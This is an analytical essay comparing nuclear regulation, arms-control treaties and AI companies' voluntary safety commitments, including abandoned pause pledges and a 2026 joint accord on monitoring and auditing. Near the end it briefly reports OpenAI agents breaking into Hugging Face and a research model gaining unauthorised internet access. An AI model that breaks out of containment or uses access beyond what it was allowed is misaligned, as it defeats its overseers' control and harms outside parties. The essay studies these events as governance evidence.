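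Part of the explanation is that regulators in the 1950s had no record of reactor accidents to learn from. *Book Review*, an essay on a history of nuclear risk, describes how they imagined the worst realistic accident and asked designers to prove that a reactor could withstand it. They also had no way to calculate how safe a whole plant was, so they wrote detailed rules for its parts. *Nuclear Power Regulation*, a critique from the 1980s, objects that the NRC kept relying mainly on such rules when it could have set performance standards and let owners decide how to meet them. This is a serious objection, but the chemical industry's code shows how the alternative can fail. If a firm decides how to meet a standard, someone else needs to set the standard and measure the result.

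*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), commissioned by the British government, makes the most thorough recent case that nuclear regulation is excessive. It concludes that Britain has become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and that regulation is central to its decline. One defence project may have to satisfy as many as six regulators, with none in the lead. Officials are blamed if something goes wrong but get no credit if a plant opens on time, so they demand precautions out of proportion to the risk. Companies that face little competition have weak reasons to object, since they can often pass on the cost.

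Fingleton proposes a single commission to make the final decision on major projects. The government, rather than each regulator, would define how much risk is tolerable. This would clarify the British rule that operators must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which has no obvious limit unless someone defines what is reasonable. Fingleton praises the industry's record and the independence of its regulators, and insists that the proposals are not intended to weaken safety. Fingleton expects safety to improve because inspectors could focus on the largest risks.

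That last claim is plausible, since the Gujarat trial found that inspections did much more good when officials could direct them at the worst plants. But if officials are too cautious because they answer only for accidents, holding them responsible for delays as well could make them too lenient, which is roughly what the inspector general thought had happened at Davis-Besse.

Some evidence also suggests that slow licensing improves safety. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that American reactors with longer reviews before receiving an operating licence later had fewer reportable safety events, even after many statistical controls. Reviewers may have found problems during the extra time. The reactors may also have differed in ways the controls missed, so the result cannot show how much safety each month of review adds, but it weakens the assumption that all the delay was waste.

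The push to loosen the rules now comes partly from companies that want electricity for AI data centres. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), published by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that governments are lowering nuclear standards to meet a timetable that reactors cannot meet anyway. Conventional plants often take ten to twenty years to develop. Companies promote small modular reactors as a faster option, but 62 designs were still at the prototype stage and only five reactors were operating.

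Guerra and Khlaaf object particularly to attacks on two long-established principles. The first is the assumption that any dose of radiation, however small, adds a risk of cancer in proportion to its size. The second is that operators should keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. Critics believe that the first exaggerates the danger of tiny doses and that the second then forces owners to spend heavily on reducing them. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that nobody has produced a well-tested replacement. They also see a conflict of interest when AI companies invest in the firms that will supply their power, because a customer that wants power quickly then has a stake in a supplier that is supposed to avoid rushing.

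They also criticise the use of AI to write licensing documents. Some of their claims about the unreliability of language models will soon be out of date, because the models have improved a great deal since 2025. Their better argument does not depend on how good the models are. An owner learns how a plant might fail by working out why it is safe, and may obtain a licence without that understanding if AI writes the document. The Fingleton review makes a related point, arguing that safety cases have become paperwork for the regulator and should serve the people who run the plant, although it also recommends AI as a tool for safety experts.

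The two sides therefore disagree less about paperwork than about whether governments acting quickly can tell useless rules from useful ones. The American reforms will test this. Besides cutting routine inspections, the NRC has shortened its licensing hearings and in May 2026 dropped a requirement for specific environmental findings, Morgan Lewis reports. Simpler hearings may not reduce safety, but cutting inspections is harder to justify because it makes inspectors less likely to notice rust in the filters, and the owner's fear of a long shutdown depends on somebody finding the fault.

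## Treaties that rely on peer review and treaties that rely on inspection

The NRC can order an American utility to close a reactor, but nobody can give that order to the United States. The UN Security Council comes closest to being a regulator of states. It can impose sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto such measures. Treaties therefore offer some evidence of how much principles can achieve without a central enforcer, though states can still pay, threaten or attack one another.

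Governments have accepted international inspectors to guard against the spread of nuclear weapons but refused them for reactor safety. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting uranium or plutonium to make them. On reactor safety it mostly gives advice. Monica Washington explains in *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime* that governments saw a secret bomb as a threat to everyone but reactor safety as a domestic matter. From 1960 the IAEA could send safety inspectors to some projects it assisted, but it never made an uninvited visit, and in 1976 it replaced the word "inspections" in its rules with "safety missions".

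### Questions about reactor safety

In April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread radioactive material across Europe, which made reactor safety look less like a domestic matter. A few years earlier, governments had been unwilling to accept binding rules on reporting accidents and helping one another afterwards, but in September 1986, 51 countries signed two treaties on those subjects within hours of their approval.

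Agreeing on how to prevent accidents took eight more years. Countries with few or no reactors mostly wanted mandatory controls run by the IAEA, while those with large nuclear programmes preferred incentives. The compromise rested on the belief that states' "enlightened self-interest" would be stronger than any outside control. The negotiators also wanted to attract countries with unsafe Soviet-designed reactors, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2010), and strict standards might have kept them away.

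The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) took effect in October 1996. Members commit to general principles, such as separating the regulator from anyone who promotes nuclear power. If a member cannot make an old reactor safe enough, it should plan to close it "as soon as practically possible", but it may consider its energy supply and economy when choosing the date. Members who disagree about the treaty consult one another and face no court or penalties.

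Members meet in Vienna, normally every three years. Beforehand, each submits a report on its nuclear safety, and the others send written questions. At the meeting they split into groups, with the countries that have the most reactors placed in different groups. Each member presents its report to its group and answers more questions, and the group then agrees by consensus on what the member does well and what it should improve. GAO reported in 1997 that American officials expected this to bring countries' practices before the "bar of world public opinion". The discussions are confidential, however, and unlike INPO's reviewers, the delegates don't inspect plants.

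Most members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety take peer review seriously. According to the Convention's *Summary Report* (2026), they sent one another 5,481 written questions before the meeting of April 2026 and answered 96 per cent of them on time. Thirteen of the 98 members submitted no report and eleven did not attend, but none of these runs a nuclear power plant. This is good evidence that governments will explain themselves to their peers without a penalty, but much weaker evidence that they will pay for safer reactors, which cost far more than answering questions.

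A country can also stay out of the convention. Iran has a power reactor at Bushehr. Before the reactor started up, Russian officials had told GAO that Russia might make further help with the plant conditional on Iran joining, but Iran has not joined.

The convention's effect on safety is hard to measure. GAO surveyed its 64 members in 2010, and most of the 32 that replied thought it useful. These governments' own programmes were under review, so their praise is not very informative. Half of the respondents said that the lack of performance measures in the reports limited the convention's usefulness. According to GAO's follow-up, the United States proposed adding such measures but could not win consensus for them in 2011, 2012 or 2013.

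Japan is the most troubling case. It joined before the convention took effect, and members held four review meetings before the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Yet its regulator still belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, which is hard to reconcile with the rule on separating regulation from promotion. Because the discussions are confidential, outsiders can't tell how hard other members pressed Japan about this. Washington (1997) had warned that reviewers might overlook problems out of sympathy, or because they hoped for lenient treatment themselves.

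Money and market access seem to have done more than the convention to close old reactors. Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia shut eight Soviet-designed reactors between 2002 and 2009, after the European Union made closure a condition of membership and offered to help with the cost. Armenia had no such offer and was short of electricity. In 1995 it restarted a reactor at Metsamor that the Soviet authorities had closed after an earthquake, and kept it running for decades. All four countries joined the convention, so it cannot explain the difference. But Armenia also had fewer other sources of power, and it made safety improvements with foreign help.

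### The amendment that failed

After Fukushima, members agreed to clearer reports and more openness. In December 2013 Switzerland tried to go further by proposing a binding amendment requiring designers of nuclear plants to aim to prevent accidents and, if one happened anyway, to avoid releases that contaminate the surrounding land for a long time. Owners of existing plants would have to use the same aims to identify and make improvements.

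The rule on existing plants was the expensive part, since more than half of the world's 438 reactors were at least 30 years old. Hans Wanner, Switzerland's top nuclear safety official, said many countries feared "massive additional costs", according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*. He thought the resistance was mainly political. Opponents also argued that the amendment would stall in national parliaments, The Japan Times (2015) reported. Their worry was reasonable, because some countries might have ratified the new rules while others kept the old ones. Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the talks and now heads the IAEA, warned against such a "two tiered, two speed" system.

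A two-thirds majority had been enough to call a conference on the proposal, but the members agreed to decide by consensus at the conference, so a few could easily block the amendment. On 9 February 2015 they dropped it and unanimously adopted a non-binding statement, the Vienna Declaration. Its text, in the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), keeps much of the Swiss aim for new plants. For existing plants it calls for "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements, and members are to follow its principles "as appropriate".

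Wanner said in one statement that the goal of improving nuclear safety worldwide "wasn't achieved", but in another, in ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, called the result "a success for nuclear safety worldwide". Both views have some merit. The declaration required members to cover its principles in their reports, and around the time of the 2017 meeting all of them had made their reports public for the first time, according to World Nuclear News' *Greater transparency for nuclear safety convention*. But the declaration did not oblige any country to make a costly improvement that it considered impractical.

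The European Union adopted binding rules on upgrading old reactors in July 2014. The European Commission could already take member governments to court, and the court could fine them. States will therefore sometimes accept enforceable safety rules, though most of these states already wanted stricter rules.

### How inspectors account for uranium

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, goes much further than peer review. Its members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must accept IAEA safeguards, which are checks that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful uses.

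The basic method resembles a bank audit. A government declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and its plants record what comes in and goes out. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 50 and ships 60, inspectors should find about 90, allowing for measurement error. They count and weigh containers, analyse samples, and check the seals and cameras they left on earlier visits. An unexplained shortage could mean that someone has taken material for a weapon. Inspectors also wipe surfaces for tiny particles, which can reveal undeclared work.

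If a government can't or won't explain what the inspectors find, the IAEA's 35-nation board can declare it non-compliant and report it to the Security Council. This resembles a regulator's pyramid of penalties, except that the board can't punish the breaches it finds.

### North Korea

The method worked quickly in North Korea, which first let inspectors check its material in 1992. The country declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the IAEA's samples suggested that it had done so several times. North Korea refused to let inspectors examine two suspected waste sites, and in April 1993 the IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council.

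The Council urged North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. In 1994, the United States negotiated a freeze on North Korea's plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors. The deal broke down in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested its first bomb in 2006. The Council then imposed sanctions with the support of China and Russia. It tightened them several times up to 2017, but North Korea kept its weapons.

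The sanctions have since lost some of their support. In March 2024 a Russian veto ended 14 years of monitoring by UN experts. Britain's ambassador has accused Russia of receiving North Korean missiles for its war in Ukraine, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). If that is true, Russia can block enforcement of sanctions against a country that supplies it with weapons.

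### Iran

The IAEA's board first reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006 for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities. Several rounds of sanctions followed (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). A 2015 deal suspended the sanctions and limited Iran to enriching uranium to 3.67 per cent. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium far beyond that limit.

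The IAEA estimated that by June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent for weapons-grade uranium. At 60 per cent, the stock would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of that isotope as enough for one bomb, so Iran had enough for about ten if it enriched the material further. At the time, inspectors were visiting Iranian sites almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, and outsiders knew a great deal about the programme.

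On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi replied that no state may suspend its safeguards obligations. Iran has since allowed visits to Bushehr and some other undamaged sites, but not to the bombed sites.

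In September 2026 the IAEA board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council again. Russia and China voted against, so the Council was unlikely to act, as The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* noted. Eight days later the two countries vetoed an extension of the expert panel on Iran sanctions.

The negotiators of the 2015 deal had foreseen this problem and included a "snapback" clause that could restore the old sanctions without giving any permanent member a veto. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025. Russia and China deny that the sanctions are legally in force, and the UN committee that should oversee them has no chair, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). The clause prevented a veto of the sanctions' formal return, but it could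 not make Russia and China enforce them.

On 13 November 2026, the IAEA reported that it still could not verify the location or condition of the enriched uranium, or conclude that Iran had diverted none of it. *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (Tabnak, 2026), an Iranian news site's copy of the report, points out that this is not evidence that Iran has diverted any. The IAEA has also never inspected an enrichment plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there the next day (Weiss, 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*), but the bombing began first.

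Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran's government blames the attacks for its non-compliance. The attacks can't fully explain it, because the original finding came before the bombing and concerned an investigation that had already lasted years. But Iran has a better argument for refusing inspections since then. According to Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote*, a second war began in February 2026, the day after the IAEA reported renewed activity near the bombed sites. If Iran expects inspectors' reports to be followed by bombing, it has a strong reason to keep inspectors out.

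Supporters of the strikes could reply that the inspectors had watched Iran's stock grow for years without anyone stopping it. The strikes badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants but also left outsiders knowing much less about what remained.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but provides no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and outsiders argued for years over whether to believe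 them. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 revealed much of the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its inspectors have verified the destruction of every stockpile that members declared, about 72,000 tonnes. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb it. Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but had not declared everything. Within seven months of another sarin attack in April 2017, investigators from the UN and the OPCW concluded that Syrian forces were responsible. Russia then vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites after a further attack in 2018, and OPCW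 members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Inspectors got much better access only after the government fell in December 2024.

The inspectors made a difference in Syria. They removed most of the declared weapons from a country at war, and investigators established responsibility for an attack within months, whereas the truth about Sverdlovsk took more than a decade to come out. But neither treaty stopped a government that was determined to cheat and was protected by its own or an ally's veto in the Security Council.

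The comparison is limited because the Soviet Union was a superpower that could probably have hidden a good deal from inspectors too, and because a biological weapons plant is easier to disguise than a chemical one, since the same equipment can make vaccines. The United States gave similar reasons in 2001 when it rejected a draft inspection system for biological weapons, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats while exposing commercial and defence secrets.

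### The states that keep their promises

Stories about violators can give a misleading picture of treaties. The lawyer Louis Henkin argued in *How Nations Behave* (1968) that nearly all states obey nearly all international law nearly all the time. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that most breaches happen because rules are vague or states lack the means to comply, not because states cheat deliberately, so help and persuasion usually work better than sanctions.

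The record on nuclear weapons gives their view some support. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today. About 190 states have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA's board has found only six in non-compliance with their safeguards: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Most of the others have never faced a serious threat of punishment, and many could afford a weapons programme.

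In the main reply, published in 1996, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states mostly sign treaties that require little beyond what they would have done anyway, so high compliance may reveal little about a treaty's influence. This is a selection effect, like the one in studies of the chemical industry's code. India, Pakistan and Israel, which wanted to keep the option of a bomb, never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other countries refrained from building nuclear weapons for reasons besides principle. South Korea, for example, gave up a weapons programme in the 1970s under pressure from the United States, which it relied on for its defence.

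A handful of cases can't show how many states a norm restrains by itself. Nor can the treaties be ranked by their number of known violators, because inspectors will expose cheating that would be missed under a treaty without them. The cases do show that inspectors do not guarantee compliance and that a country that helped write a norm may still break it in secret. Even if Henkin is right about most states, one country that cheats with nuclear or biological weapons could do enormous harm.

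## How AI companies have kept voluntary commitments

Unlike great powers, companies can be compelled by law, but governments have often asked AI companies for promises instead. Seven companies signed the first set at the White House in July 2023, eight more followed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish policies on severe risks. In September 2026, six companies signed a further pledge with President Trump. Enough time has passed to check whether companies kept the 2023 White House and 2024 Seoul commitments.

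### The White House pledges of 2023

The 2023 signatories made eight commitments. They agreed to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect their model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models can do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its maker's safeguards.

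Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53 per cent and ranged from 13 per cent for Apple to 83 per cent for OpenAI. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76 per cent of the points before discussing the rest. Random scoring with the same average would have produced agreement about half the time, so many of the decisions were debatable. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to vague promises, such as "advancing privacy", which did not specify what would count.

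Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. (The paper also gives 22.9 per cent, which is impossible if, as it reports, eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two-thirds.) The low average probably understates how well companies guard their weights. Weights are among a developer's most valuable property, so it has a commercial reason to protect them whatever it has promised. It also has good reason not to disclose how it protects them, since that could help thieves.

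The same problem affects other scores. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly. A company may have shared information with a government in confidence, or put the relevant document in a part of its website that is hard to find. But secrecy cannot explain every low score. Companies averaged only 34 per cent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and a reward scheme has to be publicised to work.

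Some scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92 per cent on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them got the points automatically because they made no models that produce either. The other half averaged 84 per cent. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something else with the opposite effect. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms hides some of the abuse.

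All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which is also how they attract customers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models. The companies seem to have kept promises most reliably when those promises matched their commercial interests, as chemical companies apparently did with accidents.

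These scores don't measure what the pledges achieved. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, and scored them once, so they could not compare companies before and after signing, or signatories with non-signatories. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74 per cent and the other companies 41 per cent, but the Forum's members are also mostly the richest developers, with the largest safety teams. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they changed because of a pledge, which would help, although companies would be judging their own sincerity.

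### The frameworks promised in Seoul

In Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a policy on which AI risks a company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a risk threshold. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

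Twelve companies had published a frontier safety framework by late 2025, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Six others, including Mistral in France and Zhipu in China, had signed the voluntary commitments but published no framework, and nobody penalised them.

The timing is some evidence that the Seoul promise changed what companies did. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the summit, so the promise cannot explain theirs. But companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and several of these appeared just before the deadline. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which made no promise in Seoul, had not published any. European rules were also on the way and may have prompted some companies. Still, a specific task with a deadline seems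 to have led firms to act that had not done so before. The task was easy, since a company can write a policy without delaying any of its models.

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, graded how much the frameworks oblige companies to do, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored the highest at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33 per cent. Cohere scored the lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

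These grades are for written promises, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests. Stelling and colleagues also chose a very demanding standard that no AI company was likely to meet so early. But they calculated that a company that copied the best existing provision on each criterion would score 54 per cent. At least one company had already put each of those provisions in writing, so the field's youth can't fully explain the low scores.

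The main weakness is how much discretion the companies kept. Under many frameworks, the company "may consider" a drastic step such as pausing development. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, and all scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. They did better on procedures for deciding whether to release a model, where ten scored at least 50 per cent. It is easier to check whether a company followed such procedures than whether it reached the right decision.

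Companies can also change a framework when it becomes inconvenient. According to Stelling and colleagues, an early draft of xAI's framework set specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final framework in August contained no such thresholds. xAI may have decided that they measured danger poorly, but a company that drops a limit just after passing it needs to explain why. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had sometimes weakened commitments without clear justification.

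### Retreat from the promise to stop

Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), using evidence up to 3 June. No company scored above a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and one indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't reconstruct a company's grade, although the institute publishes the evidence behind it.

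The three studies rank the leading American developers similarly, but their scores mean very different things:

| Company | Public evidence of keeping the 2023 pledges (Wang and colleagues) | Strength of written framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall practice, out of 4.3 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
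| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |

A spokesman for OpenAI could truthfully cite a score of 83 per cent, and a critic could cite 33 per cent, because the two scores measure different things. The first covers a loosely worded list of commitments from 2023, and the second compares a company document with the practices of airlines and reactor operators.

The index's most important finding is that all four companies in the table have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

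Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Under the third version, from February 2026, the company would consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors are doing. Anthropic argues there that if a careful developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would announce the change and first satisfy itself that it did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. According to the institute's reviewers, Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, and Meta had retreated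 too.

Gan's model of three laboratories partly supports the companies' argument. In the model, a laboratory that slows down alone achieves only about a quarter of the reduction in risk that a common speed limit would. That is still a substantial reduction, however, and Anthropic's claim that stopping alone could leave the world less safe also assumes that the company that stops is more careful than those that continue. This may be true of Anthropic, but every developer can believe it of itself, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

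Competition also cannot be the whole explanation, because the companies had rivals when they made the promises. By 2026 their models had become much more dangerous, and the thresholds were no longer distant. The companies would now have had to give up a great deal to keep the promise. Ostrom's players broke their agreements more often as the temptation grew, and the companies seem to have behaved similarly, except that they rewrote the agreement before they had to break it. Rewriting it in public is at least more honest than breaking it in secret. Although Anthropic loosened one commitment, its new policy tightened another by providing for outside reviews of its risk reports.

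Conditional promises did a lot of good in the pledge model by Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, but that model penalized cheats and let each developer see what the other was doing. AI companies have neither arrangement. If each may relax its standards when a competitor does, the least careful company can end up setting the standard for all.

Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since said they would support slowing or pausing development. According to the Future of Life Institute, each offer depends on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical terms that outsiders can verify. The offers do not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide, and no company has offered to go first.

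### Stopping without being told to

OpenAI paused some of its model development twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns by trial and error. It then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes the changes that followed. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to continually test the barriers meant to contain them.

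These pauses are the best evidence that a company in a race will sometimes slow down by itself. OpenAI does not appear to have waited for its rivals to do the same, and halting the training of its best models for eleven days must have been expensive.

OpenAI's reasons for pausing are less clear. Its staff may simply have thought it wrong to continue. But the company had revealed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and it now faces a class-action lawsuit over the break-in. A second escape could have harmed it far more than an eleven-day pause. The federal government had also ordered Anthropic to suspend a new model in June, so OpenAI had reason to fear that somebody else would impose the next pause. All three were reasons to pause, and it is impossible to tell from the pauses which of them was sufficient.

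OpenAI paused only long enough to repair a fault in its own security, as a utility does when it shuts a reactor to replace a valve. The abandoned pledges concerned a different situation, in which a company does not know how to make its next model safe and might have to wait months or years while competitors overtake it. No leading developer is known to have waited in that situation.

Other restraint has had less to do with visible legal threats. In early 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system, was too dangerous to release without tight restrictions. Anthropic gave up some sales but also avoided blame for what criminals might have done with it.

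Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a clearer case of a company acting on principle, because the government was pressing it to do the opposite. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The refusal may have pleased its staff and some customers, but a company interested only in money would probably have found agreeing easier. The refusal is the AI industry's closest parallel to Tohoku Electric's decision to build the Onagawa nuclear plant at extra height.

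A principle is less useful if a company cannot tell whether its customers are following it. The institute reports that when an interviewer asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system. He maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

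### The dismissals at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August. Most frameworks do not guarantee this kind of outside scrutiny. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

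OpenAI accused the three researchers of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It gave few details but said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation.

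The researchers dispute OpenAI's account. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the only reason the company gave, and only orally, was the way Korbak had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak added. Korbak had been warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and believed these warnings were the real reason for the firing. Balesni understood OpenAI to be implying a leak of intellectual property, and denied it. The three wrote to the company's safety committee that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

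*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a post by the blogger thezvi, who sympathises with the three, reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed them. Their opinion is weak evidence, since they have not seen the investigation. A company is entitled to keep secrets, and a safety researcher can break a reasonable rule, but OpenAI investigated and judged its own employees and has not published enough for anyone to check its account.

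The dismissals could weaken OpenAI's commitments even if they were justified. Outsiders learned that operators were asleep at Peach Bottom because engineers in the control room told the NRC. An AI company's promises also depend on employees who will report when it breaks them, and those employees now have reason to wonder which conversations with an evaluator might get them fired. Before the break-in, OpenAI's staff had raised security concerns that went unheeded, according to a New York Times report cited in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy by June 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought OpenAI had not lived up to its policy in how it treated whistleblowers.

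The case also shows that people who build these systems share principles. A petition asking the US government to set the pace of AI development had 1,386 signatories. Jasmine Wang, who signed it, guessed that they made up 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at frontier laboratories. Their appeal to the government suggests that they did not expect their companies' principles to be enough.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

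On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes much of its text. Each company promises four things:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including whether it breaks into other systems
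- an internal team to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company acts on them

This is more than most companies had promised before. Seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues graded had scored zero on internal audit, and three of those seven (OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia) have now promised to have an internal team check their controls. The first promise also covers training, so it applies before a model reaches customers. But the document is weaker than the Seoul promises in one respect, because none of its four promises requires a company to stop if it finds a danger it cannot control.

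Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. Mittelstadt criticised AI ethics codes for the same lack of sanctions. According to Business Today's *Trump's AI push*, companies may choose their own evaluators and decide whether to publish the findings. Gujarat's polluting plants also chose their auditors, but those auditors had to send their reports to a regulator. Trump told reporters that it is very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. If so, the evaluators will need a great deal of help from the companies they evaluate.

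The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. That prospect could put useful pressure on them, because a company that expects a law gains less by doing the minimum now. But in September Trump still opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse, so the threat of a law was not strong.

The day before the signing, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) described reported plans for an industry body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. The three companies had first wanted federal oversight. FINRA is an ambitious model for a voluntary body, because the law requires most brokers to join it, and it can fine or expel them under a federal agency's supervision. Without similar legal backing, a careless AI company could avoid the new authority's penalties by not joining.

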